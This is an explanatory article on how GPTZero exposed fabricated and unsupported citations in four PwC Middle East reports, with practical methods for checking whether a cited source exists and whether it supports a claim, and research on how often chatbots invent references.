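# How fabricated citations were traced in PwC Middle East reports, and how to run the same checks

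## The four PwC reports and the investigation that exposed them

PwC Middle East is the regional member firm of PwC (PricewaterhouseCoopers), one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting networks. Between 2024 and 2026 it published four reports, on artificial intelligence, public services and electric vehicles, with serious errors in their references. A few references point to publications that do not exist, and more point to real pages that do not contain what PwC attributes to them. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, traced the errors and published its findings in late July 2026 in *Chasing the Hallucinations*, where it blamed irresponsible use of AI. The Financial Times verified the findings and reported them a day later.

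A hallucinated citation is a reference, produced by a language model, to a source that does not exist or that mixes parts of several real sources. An unsupported claim cites a real source that does not contain or back the claim. People were making unsupported claims long before language models existed, so an unsupported claim is much weaker evidence of AI use than an invented source.

### The four reports

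All four are thought-leadership reports, which consulting firms publish for free to show expertise and attract clients. The trade publication International Accounting Bulletin describes them as aimed at helping PwC's partners win consulting work in the Middle East. Two of the reports end with the names and email addresses of partners and managers to contact.

The oldest of the four reports is "Agentic AI – The New Frontier in GenAI", from October 2024. It calls itself an executive playbook and urges companies and governments in the Gulf to adopt "agentic" AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human direction. It offers success stories from Siemens, the Mayo Clinic and JPMorgan Chase, and its page of don'ts includes neglecting human oversight. In 2025 PwC's Swiss firm put the report on its own site, and PwC Japan issued a translation, *エージェント型AI*.

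Transforming Governance (2025) promotes a framework called Citizen Pulse. PwC describes it on the web page *Citizen Pulse* as a way for governments to shape policy with AI-driven insights, real-time feedback and predictive analytics. According to the report, public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia already use it. GPTZero found nothing in the cited sources to support this claim, and considers Transforming Governance the most egregious of the four reports.

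PwC's "Building a Cyber-Resilient eMobility Ecosystem" (the eMobility security report) is about cyberattacks on electric cars, charging stations and the power grids behind them. It ends with recommendations for seven groups, from regulators and insurers to car owners. Its publication date is uncertain, but its newest dated sources are from 2024, and the file was online by February 2026.

The most recent report is "Shaping the GCC Mobility Landscape" (the GCC mobility report), on electric and self-driving vehicles in the Gulf Cooperation Council states. It has a 2026 copyright line and cites sources from as late as November 2025. PwC's web page presents it as a joint report with Earthna, a non-profit policy research centre established by the Qatar Foundation. Among other things, the report compares the cost of running a robotaxi with that of an ordinary taxi at Qatari prices.

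| Report | Date | Entries in the reference list | Entries GPTZero judged fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI report | October 2024 | 32 | 0 |
| Transforming Governance | 2025 | 17 | 2 |
| eMobility security report | 2024 to early 2026 | 18 | 1 |
| GCC mobility report | early 2026 | 37, plus six notes on method | 1 |

That makes four fake entries out of 104, which is fewer than the headlines suggest. The count is low partly because GPTZero calls an entry fake only if it is a "vibe citation", one whose errors are common in AI output and rare in human writing. It marked a number of other doubtful entries "unsure". The count is also low because most of the problems are claims that the cited pages do not support. GPTZero found no invented sources in the agentic AI report, but it lists three such claims there.

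### How the errors came to light

GPTZero found the four reports through an automated search it runs for publications with suspect references. The company had already used its citation-checking tool, Hallucination Check, on academic conference papers and reports from the other three Big Four firms. The tool searches for each reference online and flags any it cannot match, so it can also flag a real source whose title was badly typed.

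GPTZero's investigators did the remaining checks by hand. They looked for the nearest real publication to each doubtful entry, opened the pages that PwC had cited and compared them with the text. The work was slow because PwC often shortened its references, sometimes to little more than a title or a publisher's name. GPTZero could not confidently verify or reject some of the citations and claims.

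The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报道称普华永道《转型治理》报告有 84% 概率完全由 AI 生成* (2026), dates GPTZero's post to 28 July 2026. The Financial Times story was out by 29 July. The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026) summarised it that day and repeated a comment on the reports from Paul Esau, the GPTZero researcher the newspaper had interviewed: "The chaotic signposting of source material is symptomatic of AI-generated research." The same day, the Irish Times published *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026), and Al Bayan, in the United Arab Emirates, published *هلاوس الذكاء الاصطناعي تضرب «بي دبليو سي»* (2026).

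GPTZero traced the citations, the Financial Times confirmed its findings, and other outlets repeated them. The confirmation is valuable because the Financial Times, unlike GPTZero, was not selling a citation checker. How much it covers is less clear, because International Accounting Bulletin and The Next Web both report that the Financial Times verified GPTZero's research but don't list which references the newspaper's reporters checked themselves.

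Later coverage spread the story but added no new evidence, and some of it is slightly inaccurate. For example, PwC's agentic AI report says 73% of Middle Eastern chief executives expect generative AI to change their business significantly, but The Next Web gives the figure as 70%. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also lists the affair in its AI incident monitor, under the title *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation*. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated".

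PwC Middle East told the Financial Times that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations". PwC's revised *Shaping the GCC mobility landscape* has some changed figures and references and is marked "Last reviewed: August 2026". By November 2026, PwC's page for the eMobility security report had a notice that the website contains material made with the assistance of AI. The notice covers the whole site, so it doesn't show how these four reports were written.

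### GPTZero's interest in the result

Edward Tian, then a student at Princeton University, launched GPTZero in January 2023 to spot essays written with ChatGPT. It had four million users by mid-2024. In June 2026, about a month before the PwC investigation, the AI software company Superhuman announced a deal to buy GPTZero and promoted its hallucination detector as a way to catch fake citations before they reach the public record.

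An exposé of a famous firm is good advertising for GPTZero's Hallucination Check, and the company is open about the connection. In its post, GPTZero warns that people who rely on human verification alone will "drown", and it closes by inviting readers to try the product. It also claims that its investigations have proven its tools accurate. Four reports picked out by the company's own search cannot prove this, because they don't show how many sound reports the search wrongly flagged or how many bad ones it missed.

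The commercial interest matters less for the findings about individual references, because GPTZero publishes the disputed entries with its reasons, and anyone can look up the journal or open the cited page and disagree. It matters more for GPTZero's AI detector, which estimates from the wording alone how likely a text is to be machine-written. GPTZero reports an 84% chance that Transforming Governance is entirely AI-generated, a figure that IT之家 put in its headline. Readers can run the software again, but they have no independent way to check whether the figure is right.

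### Why language models write references that do not exist

A language model is a computer program that predicts what text is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. A chatbot such as ChatGPT uses a language model to write an answer one word or part of a word at a time, adding each to the text so far before predicting the next.

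References are easy to imitate in this way because they have a regular form: surnames and initials, then a year, a title, a journal, a volume, page numbers and sometimes a DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent registered code for a publication). Famous works appear so often in the training text that a model can often reproduce their details correctly. On a narrow subject, the training text may contain little or nothing to reproduce, but the model still generates surnames, a title and a journal that are likely in texts of this kind. The model does not check the result against a library catalogue. Because the same process produces both correct and invented references, they read equally fluently, and the wording gives little warning that a reference is invented.

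The eMobility security report has an entry that closely fits this description. It attributes a 2024 article on electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh to three authors, all with common Saudi surnames. The entry names a real journal, the *Journal of Transport & Health*, and gives a volume, issue, page numbers and DOI, but GPTZero found no trace of the article. Nobody has published a record of how the entry got into the report, so any explanation is an inference, but an ordinary typing or copying mistake seems unlikely to have created a whole article.

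Many chatbots can also search the web before they answer. The software sends a query to a search engine and copies text from the results into the model's input, and the model then writes an answer with links to those pages. The links usually lead to real pages because they come from the search results, but the model still generates the sentences around them by prediction. It may misread a chart, pair a figure from one page with the link to another, or put a link after a statement that came from its training data and appears nowhere on the linked page.

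Pasting such an answer into a report adds an unsupported claim with a working link. The 73% figure in the agentic AI report looks like an example. PwC attributes it to its own survey of chief executives, but the footnote links to an article on the technology site VentureBeat. GPTZero found that the article mentions neither the survey nor the number. A hurried human author could have made the same mistake.

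The contrast is only a tendency. A model answering from memory often gets a reference right, and a chatbot with web search can still garble one or add a source it never retrieved. One document can also contain traces of both. The eMobility security report's 18 references include the untraceable Riyadh article and, ten entries earlier, a news article whose link still contains a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses.

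### The order of the checks

It helps to check first whether a cited source exists, which a title search or DOI lookup often shows within minutes. If it does exist, the investigator reads it to see whether it supports the claim. This second check takes far longer, and it revealed most of the errors that GPTZero lists in the PwC reports.

The next check is the web address, which can show that a link passed through a chatbot. This can happen even when the reference is sound, so it is evidence of how the authors worked but not, by itself, of a mistake. Whether a person or a machine made the errors is best judged last, because that judgement depends on the results of the other checks and is the most likely to be wrong.

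## Checking whether a cited source exists

A full academic reference has half a dozen parts that anyone can look up separately. A typing mistake usually affects only one part, while an invented reference tends to have several wrong. Checking every part against the publisher's record and noting which ones match, even if the first looks wrong, helps to tell the two apart.

### The steps

The search starts with the title, the part least likely to match by accident. Putting it in quotation marks limits the search to those exact words, and it helps to try a scholarly search engine as well as a general one. If nothing turns up, the next step is to search again without the quotation marks or the subtitle and add one author's surname, since people often shorten or mistype titles. A hit counts only if it leads to the work itself, not to another reference list, because people copy invented references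 too.

How much a failed search proves depends on the kind of source. A journal article from the past decade normally has a publisher's page and entries in several databases, so finding no trace of one is strong evidence that it doesn't exist. Company web pages and government leaflets often disappear or change title, so failing to find one means little.

The next step is to enter the DOI on the DOI Foundation's lookup page, which should open the publisher's page for the cited work. If the DOI is unknown or opens a different article, something is wrong with the reference, but the source may still be real. *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista, 2025) describes an earlier test in which Mugaanyi and colleagues checked 102 references written by ChatGPT-3.5. About 75% of the references were to real sources, but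 only 32.7% of the DOIs in the natural sciences and 8.5% in the humanities were correct.

A working DOI shows only that some publication has that code, so the reference's authors, year, volume and pages still need comparing with the journal's own table of contents. This comparison is useful even when the title search has found nothing, because journals number their volumes and articles in regular ways. If the journal had no such volume in that year, the reference can't be right as printed.

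Checking a web page takes one more step, which is to look for an archived copy before calling a dead link fake, because links break when organisations rebuild their sites. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of many pages, which anyone can look up by address. A copy proves that the page existed on that date, but a missing copy proves little because the archive lacks many pages.

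The reference list of PwC's *Transforming governance* has a good example of why this matters. It includes three undated references to PwC's own pages about customer experience. For two of them, the nearest matches that GPTZero found are archived copies, from March 2021 and January 2025, at exactly the addresses printed in the report. For the third, it found a page on PwC's Australian site in a different folder. An investigator who had only clicked on the links might have accused PwC of inventing PwC publications. (The entries are still a mess: GPTZero thinks all three refer to the same 2018 report under different titles.)

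### The Riyadh air-quality article

Reference 14 of the eMobility security report is the clearest of the four fake entries. PwC credits the article, "The impact of electric vehicle adoption on urban air quality in Riyadh", to S. A. Alotaibi, M. A. Alghamdi and A. H. Alzahrani. GPTZero's published explanation is a single line, but the journal's numbering is public, so anyone can check the citation further.

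SafetyLit, a database of injury and safety research, lists articles from the *Journal of Transport & Health* by year, volume, issue and page. The table compares the printed reference with the journal's practice.

| Part of the reference | As PwC printed it | The journal's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Year and volume | 2024, volume 24 | Volume 24 is from 2022; 2024 began with volume 34 |
| Issue | 4 | No issue numbers in volume 24 |
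| Pages | 151–162 | Six-digit article numbers instead of page ranges |
| End of the DOI | 10015 | The six-digit article number, such as 101290 |

RELX, the parent company of the journal's publisher, Elsevier, also dates volume 24 to March 2022. SafetyLit lists about three dozen articles in that volume, none of them about Riyadh or electric cars. The list may be incomplete, so the missing title is weaker evidence than the numbering.

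The reference might be to a real article, with volume 24 a typing error for 34. That would make the volume match the year, but it wouldn't explain the issue number or the page range. The journal used both in its first three years, 2014 to 2016, when it published four numbered issues a year, but it had dropped issue numbers by 2017 and page ranges by 2021. The reference doesn't fit the early years either, because page numbers continued from one issue to the next and no fourth issue began before page 211.

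The DOI doesn't look like a simple slip either. It begins correctly, with Elsevier's prefix and the journal's abbreviation, and then has the year 2024 and the number 10015. The journal's genuine DOIs from recent years end in a six-digit article number, but this one has five digits. A dropped digit probably doesn't explain the difference. The journal's 2024 articles start at about 101724, and the closest number you can make by adding one digit to 10015 is 102015, about 290 higher. The journal used only about 200 numbers in 2023, so 102015 would probably belong to an article from 2025.

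The title, year and volume, issue, pages and DOI all fail the check, and only the journal's name passes. Turning a real article's details into these would take an unlikely series of mistakes.

The authors' names don't help confirm that the cited paper exists. SafetyLit lists a 2023 article in the same journal under the name Alzahrani, but it is about neck pain and driving posture. An investigator who searched for the name and journal without the title could easily mistake it for the cited paper.

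PwC cites the reference, with two others, after a sentence about hot desert climates, which says that manufacturers are improving the cooling of electric car batteries and that the cybersecurity of these cooling systems is becoming critical. An article about air quality in Riyadh would be a strange source for that even if it existed. Its title shares a region and a type of vehicle with the sentence, but mentions neither cooling nor cybersecurity. Comparing the title with the sentence would have been enough to raise doubts before any search.

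### A real article with the wrong authors

The fake entry in the GCC mobility report needs a different check, because a search finds the article immediately. PwC correctly lists the title, "Autonomous Driving. A Crash Explained in Detail", and the publication details, *Applied Sciences*, volume 9, issue 23, article 5126. But the entry gives the authors as M. Christoph and H. Schober and the year as 2018.

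Betz, Heilmeier, Wischnewski, Stahl and Lienkamp, all researchers at the Technical University of Munich, actually wrote *Autonomous Driving*. The journal received their manuscript on 2 October 2019 and published it on 26 November, so nobody could have cited it in 2018. None of the five has the first name Christoph, which rules out a simple swap of first and last names. According to the publisher's page, *Autonomous Driving* describes the crash of a driverless racing car while its software was in control, and proposes a general method for describing such crashes.

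An investigator who checks only that the article exists would pass this reference. Finding the errors requires comparing the names and date with the article's first page, which takes perhaps a minute. The reference is weaker evidence of invention than the Riyadh entry, because a reader can find the article from the volume and article number, and a person could have made the same error by pasting one paper's author names next to another paper's title. GPTZero classes it as fake because mixing parts of different sources is typical of language models.

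### Two titles that nobody published

The other two fake entries are at the end of the reference list in Transforming Governance. They are unnumbered and aren't cited for any particular statement. One is an undated article, "Artificial intelligence in government services", attributed to *MIT Technology Review*. The other is a 2018 report, "The Fourth Industrial Revolution: Smart cities and AI applications", attributed to the World Economic Forum.

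Neither citation has a DOI, a named author or a page number. The first links to the magazine's page for everything it has tagged as artificial intelligence, and the second links to the Forum's general page of reports. That leaves only the titles to check, by searching each publisher's output for them.

GPTZero found no article in *MIT Technology Review* with that title. Its nearest match, an article about running AI in the public sector, dates from April 2026. PwC's report has a 2025 copyright line, so that article can't be the source. It is always worth checking that a proposed match is older than the document that cites it.

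GPTZero found several World Economic Forum reports with similar titles, but none with the cited title. The closest match was a September 2018 Forum press release about a report on cities and the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The year and subject fit, so the citation may be a garbled version of a real publication.

These two verdicts are less certain than the one on the Riyadh article, because organisations rename and withdraw web publications, and a search can't completely rule that out. Somebody could also have made up a label for a topic page, which would be just as useless to a reader as an invented source. Elsewhere in the same list, PwC uses its own labels in place of titles, such as "Saudi Vision 2030 homepage" and "Denmark government e-services platform". But these two entries each look like a formal reference to a single titled work. Both give the publisher's name in the author's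 place and again after the title, and the Forum entry also has a year of publication.

### What GPTZero counts as a vibe citation

GPTZero defines a vibe citation as one that probably resulted from the use of generative AI, and it judges this by the type of error. The definition covers references that combine or paraphrase the titles, authors or locators of real sources (a locator is a detail for finding the work, such as a page number or DOI). It also covers references with an invented author, title, address, DOI, journal or publisher. Smaller changes can also qualify: adding or dropping authors, lengthening or shortening a title, or guessing a full first name from an initial. Obvious spelling mistakes, dead links and missing locators don't qualify, because people make those errors too.

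GPTZero sorts references into real, flawed and hallucinated, and illustrates the difference with the 2015 *Nature* paper "Deep learning", by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. A flawed version shortens the first names and misspells the title as "Deep leaning", but readers can still identify the paper. The hallucinated version keeps the title but credits "Samuel LeCun Jackson" and gives the journal as "Science & Nature" and the year as 2021.

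The line between flawed and hallucinated references is less clear than the example suggests. GPTZero lists dropping an author as an AI-type error, but its second example of a merely flawed reference also has an author missing. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the errors as a whole look human.

PwC's reference 15 shows how GPTZero handles a borderline case. The entry names six authors, beginning with A. Brighente, and its DOI leads to a real preprint (a version researchers post online themselves), *Electric Vehicles Security and Privacy* (2023). PwC gives the right title and year but lists the journal as *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*, while a co-author's website lists the paper under *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems*. IEEE and ACM are both large professional associations that publish many journals with similar names.

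GPTZero calls the Brighente reference a likely hallucination but marks it "unsure" to give authors the benefit of the doubt. That seems right. A wrong journal could count as an invented one under the definition, but the rest of the entry is correct and the DOI leads to the paper. Someone who had only the preprint could have guessed the journal or picked the wrong one from a menu in reference software. The paper is also relevant to the report, since it covers electric vehicle security.

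GPTZero was similarly lenient with Transforming Governance. It judged two of the 17 sources to be verifiable hallucinations and says another seven are unverifiable or only loosely match something real, although its table marks only six as "unsure". One of these is a 2023 World Bank reference with no title. Another adds the words "Digital government and citizen engagement" before the title of a real OECD publication, the Digital Government Policy Framework. GPTZero defines lengthening a title as an AI-type error, so a stricter reader could have called this source fake too.

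This leniency is one reason only four entries in the four reports met the definition. The other is that many of PwC's references contain hardly any details that could be wrong. In the eMobility security report, eight of the 18 entries are only a web address. An entry like that has no author or title that could be invented, so it passes if the address works. The page may still not support the statement it is cited for, but an existence check won't reveal that. A low count of fake references is therefore only mild reassurance about a report whose references are this short.

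### How often chatbots invent references

Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista tested the free versions of eight chatbots in February 2025. They posed as a university student and asked each chatbot for ten academic references in each of five subjects, from cardiology to art history. They checked the authors, year, title, source and location of each reference. Of the 400 references, 26.5% were fully correct, 33.8% were partly correct, and 39.8% were badly wrong or entirely fabricated. Grok and DeepSeek fabricated none, and Copilot, Perplexity and Claude fabricated the most. Journal articles were more often fabricated than books.

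A third of the references fell in the middle group. They were partly right, like PwC's crash article and Brighente entry, and many would have passed a quick title search.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports a much larger test. Naser asked ten language models from six developers for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models had no web search. A program checked the 69,557 references they produced against the large publication databases CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The share the program classed as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5. None of the models gave any formal references when the prompt didn't ask for them.

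The wording of the request also mattered. When Naser asked for "recent and influential" work, 74.1% of the references were hallucinated, compared with 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" work. Both figures are well above the average for the whole test, so they must come from only some of the prompts. Every model did worse on recent work, which fits the explanation that models reproduce famous references well but make up details of obscure ones. Naser also cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders. Electric cars and air quality in Riyadh is a narrow and recent subject.

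Naser's program scores each match out of 100. Title similarity is worth up to 60 points, the authors 20 and the year 20. A score of 80 or more counts as confirmed, 65 to 79 as probable, and anything lower as hallucinated. PwC's entry for the crash article has the right title but the wrong authors and year, so it would score 60 and count as hallucinated, assuming that a year's difference earns no points. PwC's Brighente reference would score 100 against the preprint, because the formula ignores the journal. Although the formula was designed for a different purpose, these results match those of GPTZero, which called the crash article fake but not the Brighente reference.

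The rates are probably somewhat too high, although Naser describes them as conservative. Naser had another AI model, this time with web search, look for 225 of the references. All 75 confirmed matches were real, and so were 71 of the 75 probable matches, but the published rates count only confirmed matches as real. Eight of the 75 references classed as hallucinated also turned out to exist.

Both tests are also getting old, and many of the models Naser tested were small and cheap, so neither test measures how often the best models of late 2026 invent references. Their age matters less for the PwC case, because people were using models like these when the firm published its reports.

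PwC's four fake entries out of 104 come to under 4%, well below the fabrication rate of even the best model in Naser's test. The writers probably didn't ask a chatbot without web search for a list of references and paste it in unchanged. A mixture of human work, web search and a few references written from memory would fit better, though this rate isn't enough to confirm it.

### How often the citation checker is wrong

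GPTZero says its Hallucination Check catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. It acknowledges that false alarms are more common, but its post on PwC doesn't give their rate. That rate matters because most references in most documents are real and could be wrongly flagged.

Naser's figures give a rough estimate of how often a similar kind of check wrongly flags real references. The program found no confirmed match for about 29,000 references. If eight in 75 of those were real, as in the sample, it missed about 3,100 real works and correctly matched about 40,500, so it wrongly flagged around 7% of the real references.

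If 40 of 1,000 references are fake, about the same proportion as in PwC's lists, a checker that catches 99% of the fakes will flag 39 or 40 of them. If it also flags 7% of the 960 real ones, that adds 67 false alarms, so more than 60% of the flagged references will be real. The estimate depends on a sample of only 75, and GPTZero's tool may do better or worse than Naser's program. PwC's shortened references are probably harder to match than the full academic ones in Naser's test, which would mean more false alarms.

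A flag from such a tool is a reason to look up the reference by hand, as GPTZero's investigators did for the PwC reports.

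## Checking whether a real source supports the claim

A reference can be correct in every detail and still lead to a page unrelated to the sentence citing it. Most of the errors in the PwC reports are of this kind, and finding them requires opening and reading each source.

### The steps

The first step is to isolate the claim, since one sentence can contain several and a source may support only some of them. In the eMobility security report, PwC says that around 60% of electric vehicle owners in the United States are concerned about the cybersecurity of their vehicles and charging systems. A source for that claim would need to include a survey that asked American owners about cybersecurity and had a result near 60%. A footnote number in the middle of a sentence may apply only to the words before it.

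The next step is to open the link and look up the title separately, because they can lead to different sources. GPTZero found that reference 5 of the agentic AI report combines the title of one article with the link to another.

The investigator then searches the page for the most distinctive part of the claim, usually a number, name or technical term. Numbers may need several searches, because an author can write 3.58 million as 3,580,000 or round it to 3.6m. A browser's search function usually misses text inside images, so the investigator has to check charts by eye. They also have to read the text around each match, because the same number or term can appear in a sentence about something else.

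Dates are worth comparing even when the search finds the source. A source can't be evidence for something that happened after it was published, and a report can't have drawn on an announcement made after the report came out.

The last step is to grade the result. A claim is supported if the source contains it, and contradicted if the source gives a different answer to the same question. Otherwise the source is unrelated to the claim, although it may be about the same subject. GPTZero labels both contradictions and unrelated sources "Not Supported", but a contradiction is a reason to think the claim is false, while an unrelated source is not evidence either way.

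### Citizen Pulse

The most serious unsupported claim is on page 8 of Transforming Governance, where PwC presents six countries as leaders in listening to their citizens and says four of them use Citizen Pulse.

| Country | Who uses Citizen Pulse, according to PwC | What the footnote links to | Where the footnote number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Danish public institutions | Home page of Borger.dk, the public services portal | After the portal's name |
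| Saudi Arabia | Public institutions | Home page of Vision 2030, the national development plan | After the plan's name |
| United States | Federal agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration | 2022 press release from Qualtrics, a survey software company | After the sentence about the two agencies |
| Australia | No user named, but the example is about federal and state services | Home page of myGov, the federal services portal | After the portal's name and after a sentence about feedback |

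GPTZero found no mention of Citizen Pulse on any of the four pages. The Qualtrics press release doesn't mention Veterans Affairs or the Social Security Administration either.

The American example is the clearest failure. Its footnote comes directly after the claim about the two agencies and leads to a specific document that could have named them. In the other three examples, the sentence about Citizen Pulse has no footnote of its own. On a generous reading, PwC only meant to show where Borger.dk or myGov is, and GPTZero allows that PwC may have meant some of its sources to support only part of a passage. That reading makes the references less misleading, but leaves PwC with no source for the claim that these governments use its framework.

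Few governments would list their consultants' tools on their home page, so the missing name is weak evidence that Denmark doesn't use Citizen Pulse. GPTZero therefore looked further and found no public evidence for the Danish or the Saudi claim. A contract could be confidential, but that seems unlikely when PwC named the customer in a marketing report. PwC is best placed to produce evidence, but its statement to the Financial Times mentioned only an update to some citations.

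However, GPTZero found signs that PwC Australia ran surveys under the name Citizen Pulse between 2018 and 2023, including one in New South Wales. PwC has since taken down the survey's landing page and final report. GPTZero doesn't think the surveys are connected to the framework in Transforming Governance, but PwC's Australian example does mention Service NSW, the state's services portal. A person or program may have found the old surveys and treated them and the framework as the same product.

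GPTZero also concedes that its verdict depends on what Citizen Pulse is, which PwC never clearly defines. There are three possible readings:

- **A distinct PwC method that analyses many kinds of data with AI.** GPTZero found no evidence that any of the four governments uses such a thing.
- **A survey.** PwC did run one by that name in Australia. That still doesn't show that the Australian government uses it, and it doesn't help with the other three countries.
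- **Any real-time analysis of public feedback.** Most governments do some of this, so the claim would be true but would say nothing about PwC's product.

The first reading fits PwC's own description best. Transforming Governance contrasts Citizen Pulse with "relying solely on traditional methods such as surveys", and PwC promotes it online as a combination of AI, live feedback and prediction. But page 9 of the report also uses "capturing the citizen pulse", in lower case, for anything governments do to learn what people think, beginning with paper-style surveys. A reader can easily mistake the ordinary phrase for the brand name, and the author may have done so too.

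The footnotes don't support the claims under any of the three readings. GPTZero goes further and says that PwC appears to have hallucinated both the product and its government customers. The evidence that the customers were hallucinated is fairly strong, since the claims about them are specific and nobody has produced a source. The evidence that the product was hallucinated is weaker, because a consulting firm can create a framework by describing it and offering to sell it.

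On page 13, PwC makes a related claim that regions with "AI-enabled Citizen Pulse systems" have seen more reliable services and fewer complaints about utilities. This claim is even harder to check because it doesn't name a region, give a figure or cite a source. GPTZero calls it "almost certainly fake", which follows if no government has adopted the framework.

### A number that may belong to something else

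GPTZero lists three unsupported claims from each of the other reports. The one that looks most like a simple factual error is in the GCC mobility report, where PwC says China has the world's largest charging network, "with almost 13m". The footnote leads to *Global EV Outlook 2025* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics. According to GPTZero, the IEA reports that China had 3.58 million public charging points in 2024.

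GPTZero says PwC confused chargers with cars, citing the IEA's 2026 data, which it says show 13 million electric cars sold in China since 2010. But PwC's preceding sentence says China sold nearly 13 million electric vehicles in 2024 alone. If that is correct, GPTZero's figure can't be quite right. PwC's preceding sentence is also a more obvious source for the number, and a person could have copied it into the next line as easily as a language model could.

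PwC may also have the right number but the wrong source. The IEA figure covers only public charging points, but PwC's sentence doesn't contain the word "public". A count that included private chargers at homes and workplaces would be much larger, and "almost 13m" may be such a total from a source that PwC doesn't cite. PwC's eMobility security report forecasts that China will have 9.81 million charging points when it has 247.5 million electric vehicles. The GCC mobility report says China has already built more than that, so the two figures probably don't count the same things.

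The IEA source therefore contradicts the claim if PwC meant public chargers, and leaves it unsupported if PwC meant all chargers. In the revised report, PwC changed the number to "almost 3m" and kept the same IEA reference. If GPTZero read the IEA's figure correctly, the new number is also wrong, because people wouldn't normally describe 3.58 million as "almost 3m".

### Sources on another subject

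In the eMobility security report, PwC recommends that car makers work with battery factories under "Extended Producer Responsibility", a policy that makes manufacturers responsible for their products at the end of their lives. PwC cites a web page about this policy, but GPTZero found that the page is about American state laws and proposals on product packaging, with nothing about batteries.

This reference would pass a quick search because the page is full of the right term, so the investigator has to check what the term applies to. The footnote comes right after PwC's short definition of the policy, so the page may well support the definition. But it can't support the advice about batteries, which is the part a car maker would act on.

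A stranger example is a chart of five "global megatrends" in the GCC mobility report, from climate change to longer lives. PwC's only reference for it was a statement by the German Bus and Coach Association. GPTZero says that the statement, which is entirely in German, supports none of the claims. A bus association might discuss one item in the chart, a coming shortage of 87,000 drivers in Germany, but it is an unlikely source for the share of the world's population that will live in cities. The revised report has four new references for the chart and now cites a news site for expatriates for the driver shortage.

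### Sources on the right subject without the fact

The PwC report cites two sources for the claim that 60% of American car owners are worried. One is an academic paper by Aljohani and Almutairi, whose title begins "A comprehensive survey of cyberattacks on EVs". The other is an article in the Indian newspaper The Hindu on whether American concerns about Chinese electric cars are justified. GPTZero did not find the figure in either one.

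In the title of an academic paper, "survey" usually means a review of earlier research, so there is no reason to expect an opinion poll in this one. The article's title refers to a country's concerns, while the claim is about car owners' concerns. These mismatches are easy to miss because both titles sound relevant. The 60% may still come from a real poll, but no one, including PwC staff, can tell from these references alone.

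Three more of GPTZero's examples are similar:

- In the eMobility security report, PwC says that governments in the region are adopting AI-driven cybersecurity. The source is a United Nations press release from 2020 about two regulations for vehicle manufacturers, and it mentions neither the governments nor AI-driven security. It is also too old to show what they were doing in 2024.
- In the GCC mobility report, PwC attributes a chart of car sales by level of automation to a World Economic Forum report on Saudi Arabia. GPTZero found neither the chart nor its data there. The revised version cites a different Forum report, from April 2025, so PwC may originally have named the right publisher and the wrong publication.
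- In the agentic AI report, PwC describes some AI agents as "thinking fast" and others as reasoning slowly, and gives a ChatGPT model as an example of each. This is the reference with a mismatched title and link, and GPTZero found neither the distinction nor the models in either article. PwC also calls the second model "ChatGPT-1o". OpenAI's name for it was o1, which PwC could have seen in the title of another article in the same reference list.

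### Dates that don't fit

The agentic AI report includes a success story about the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. PwC says the clinic's radiology system uses NVIDIA Clara, a medical software platform from the chip maker NVIDIA, and cites an article on the clinic's approach to AI. GPTZero found that the article doesn't mention Clara. GPTZero also notes that the clinic announced a collaboration with NVIDIA in January 2025, three months after PwC published the report.

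The date rules out the announcement as PwC's source, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. A hospital can use a company's software for years before the two announce a partnership, or without ever announcing one. The footnote still doesn't support the claim, because the cited article doesn't contain the name.

Even a perfect source for Clara would leave most of the story unsupported. PwC also says that the clinic cut diagnostic times by 30% and unnecessary procedures by 15%, and neither figure has a footnote. Each of the report's 19 success stories has a single footnote, attached to the technology rather than the results. Some of the cited pages probably contain the results too. But 15% appears in nine of the 19 stories, for activities as different as drilling for oil and managing shop inventories, so those figures are a good place to start checking further.

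The story about JPMorgan Chase has a clearer problem with dates. It concerns COiN, a system the bank uses to analyse legal documents. PwC lists COiN's technology as "Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT)", the family of language models behind ChatGPT. TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* dates the bank's project to 2017, but OpenAI didn't publish its first GPT model until 2018. JPMorgan could have added a GPT model later, but the original system can't have used one.

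### Tracing second-hand reports back to the page

TechSpot also reports that PwC's only source for the JPMorgan story was a blog post by a teenager with 280 followers. PwC's reference list partly confirms this. Reference 11 in the agentic AI report is a Medium post by "THE AI ZONE". The list doesn't include the author's age or number of followers, and GPTZero's post doesn't mention the blogger. TechSpot probably took those details from the Financial Times, which it cites elsewhere.

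The blog post may contain everything PwC attributes to it, in which case the claim would pass the check. The post would still be a poor source, because a blogger with no connection to the bank has no way of knowing how many hours its lawyers saved. An investigator who finds the claim in a source should ask how the author knew it, and look for the original if the author read it elsewhere.

TechSpot's own summary needs the same check. TechSpot wrote that PwC credited the project with saving the bank millions of dollars. In the report, PwC claims savings of 360,000 hours a year but gives no sum of money.

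The survey of chief executives can be traced the same way. The Next Web's 70% and TechSpot's "nearly 70%" are presumably rounded from the 73% in the agentic AI report. PwC (2024) gave the same 73% in its 23 January press release about the survey, so the claim matches PwC's own findings and only the footnote to VentureBeat is wrong.

The press release contains the figure 73% twice. The first is the share of chief executives who expected economic growth in the region to improve. Someone who searched for the number and stopped there could have wrongly concluded that the press release didn't support the claim.

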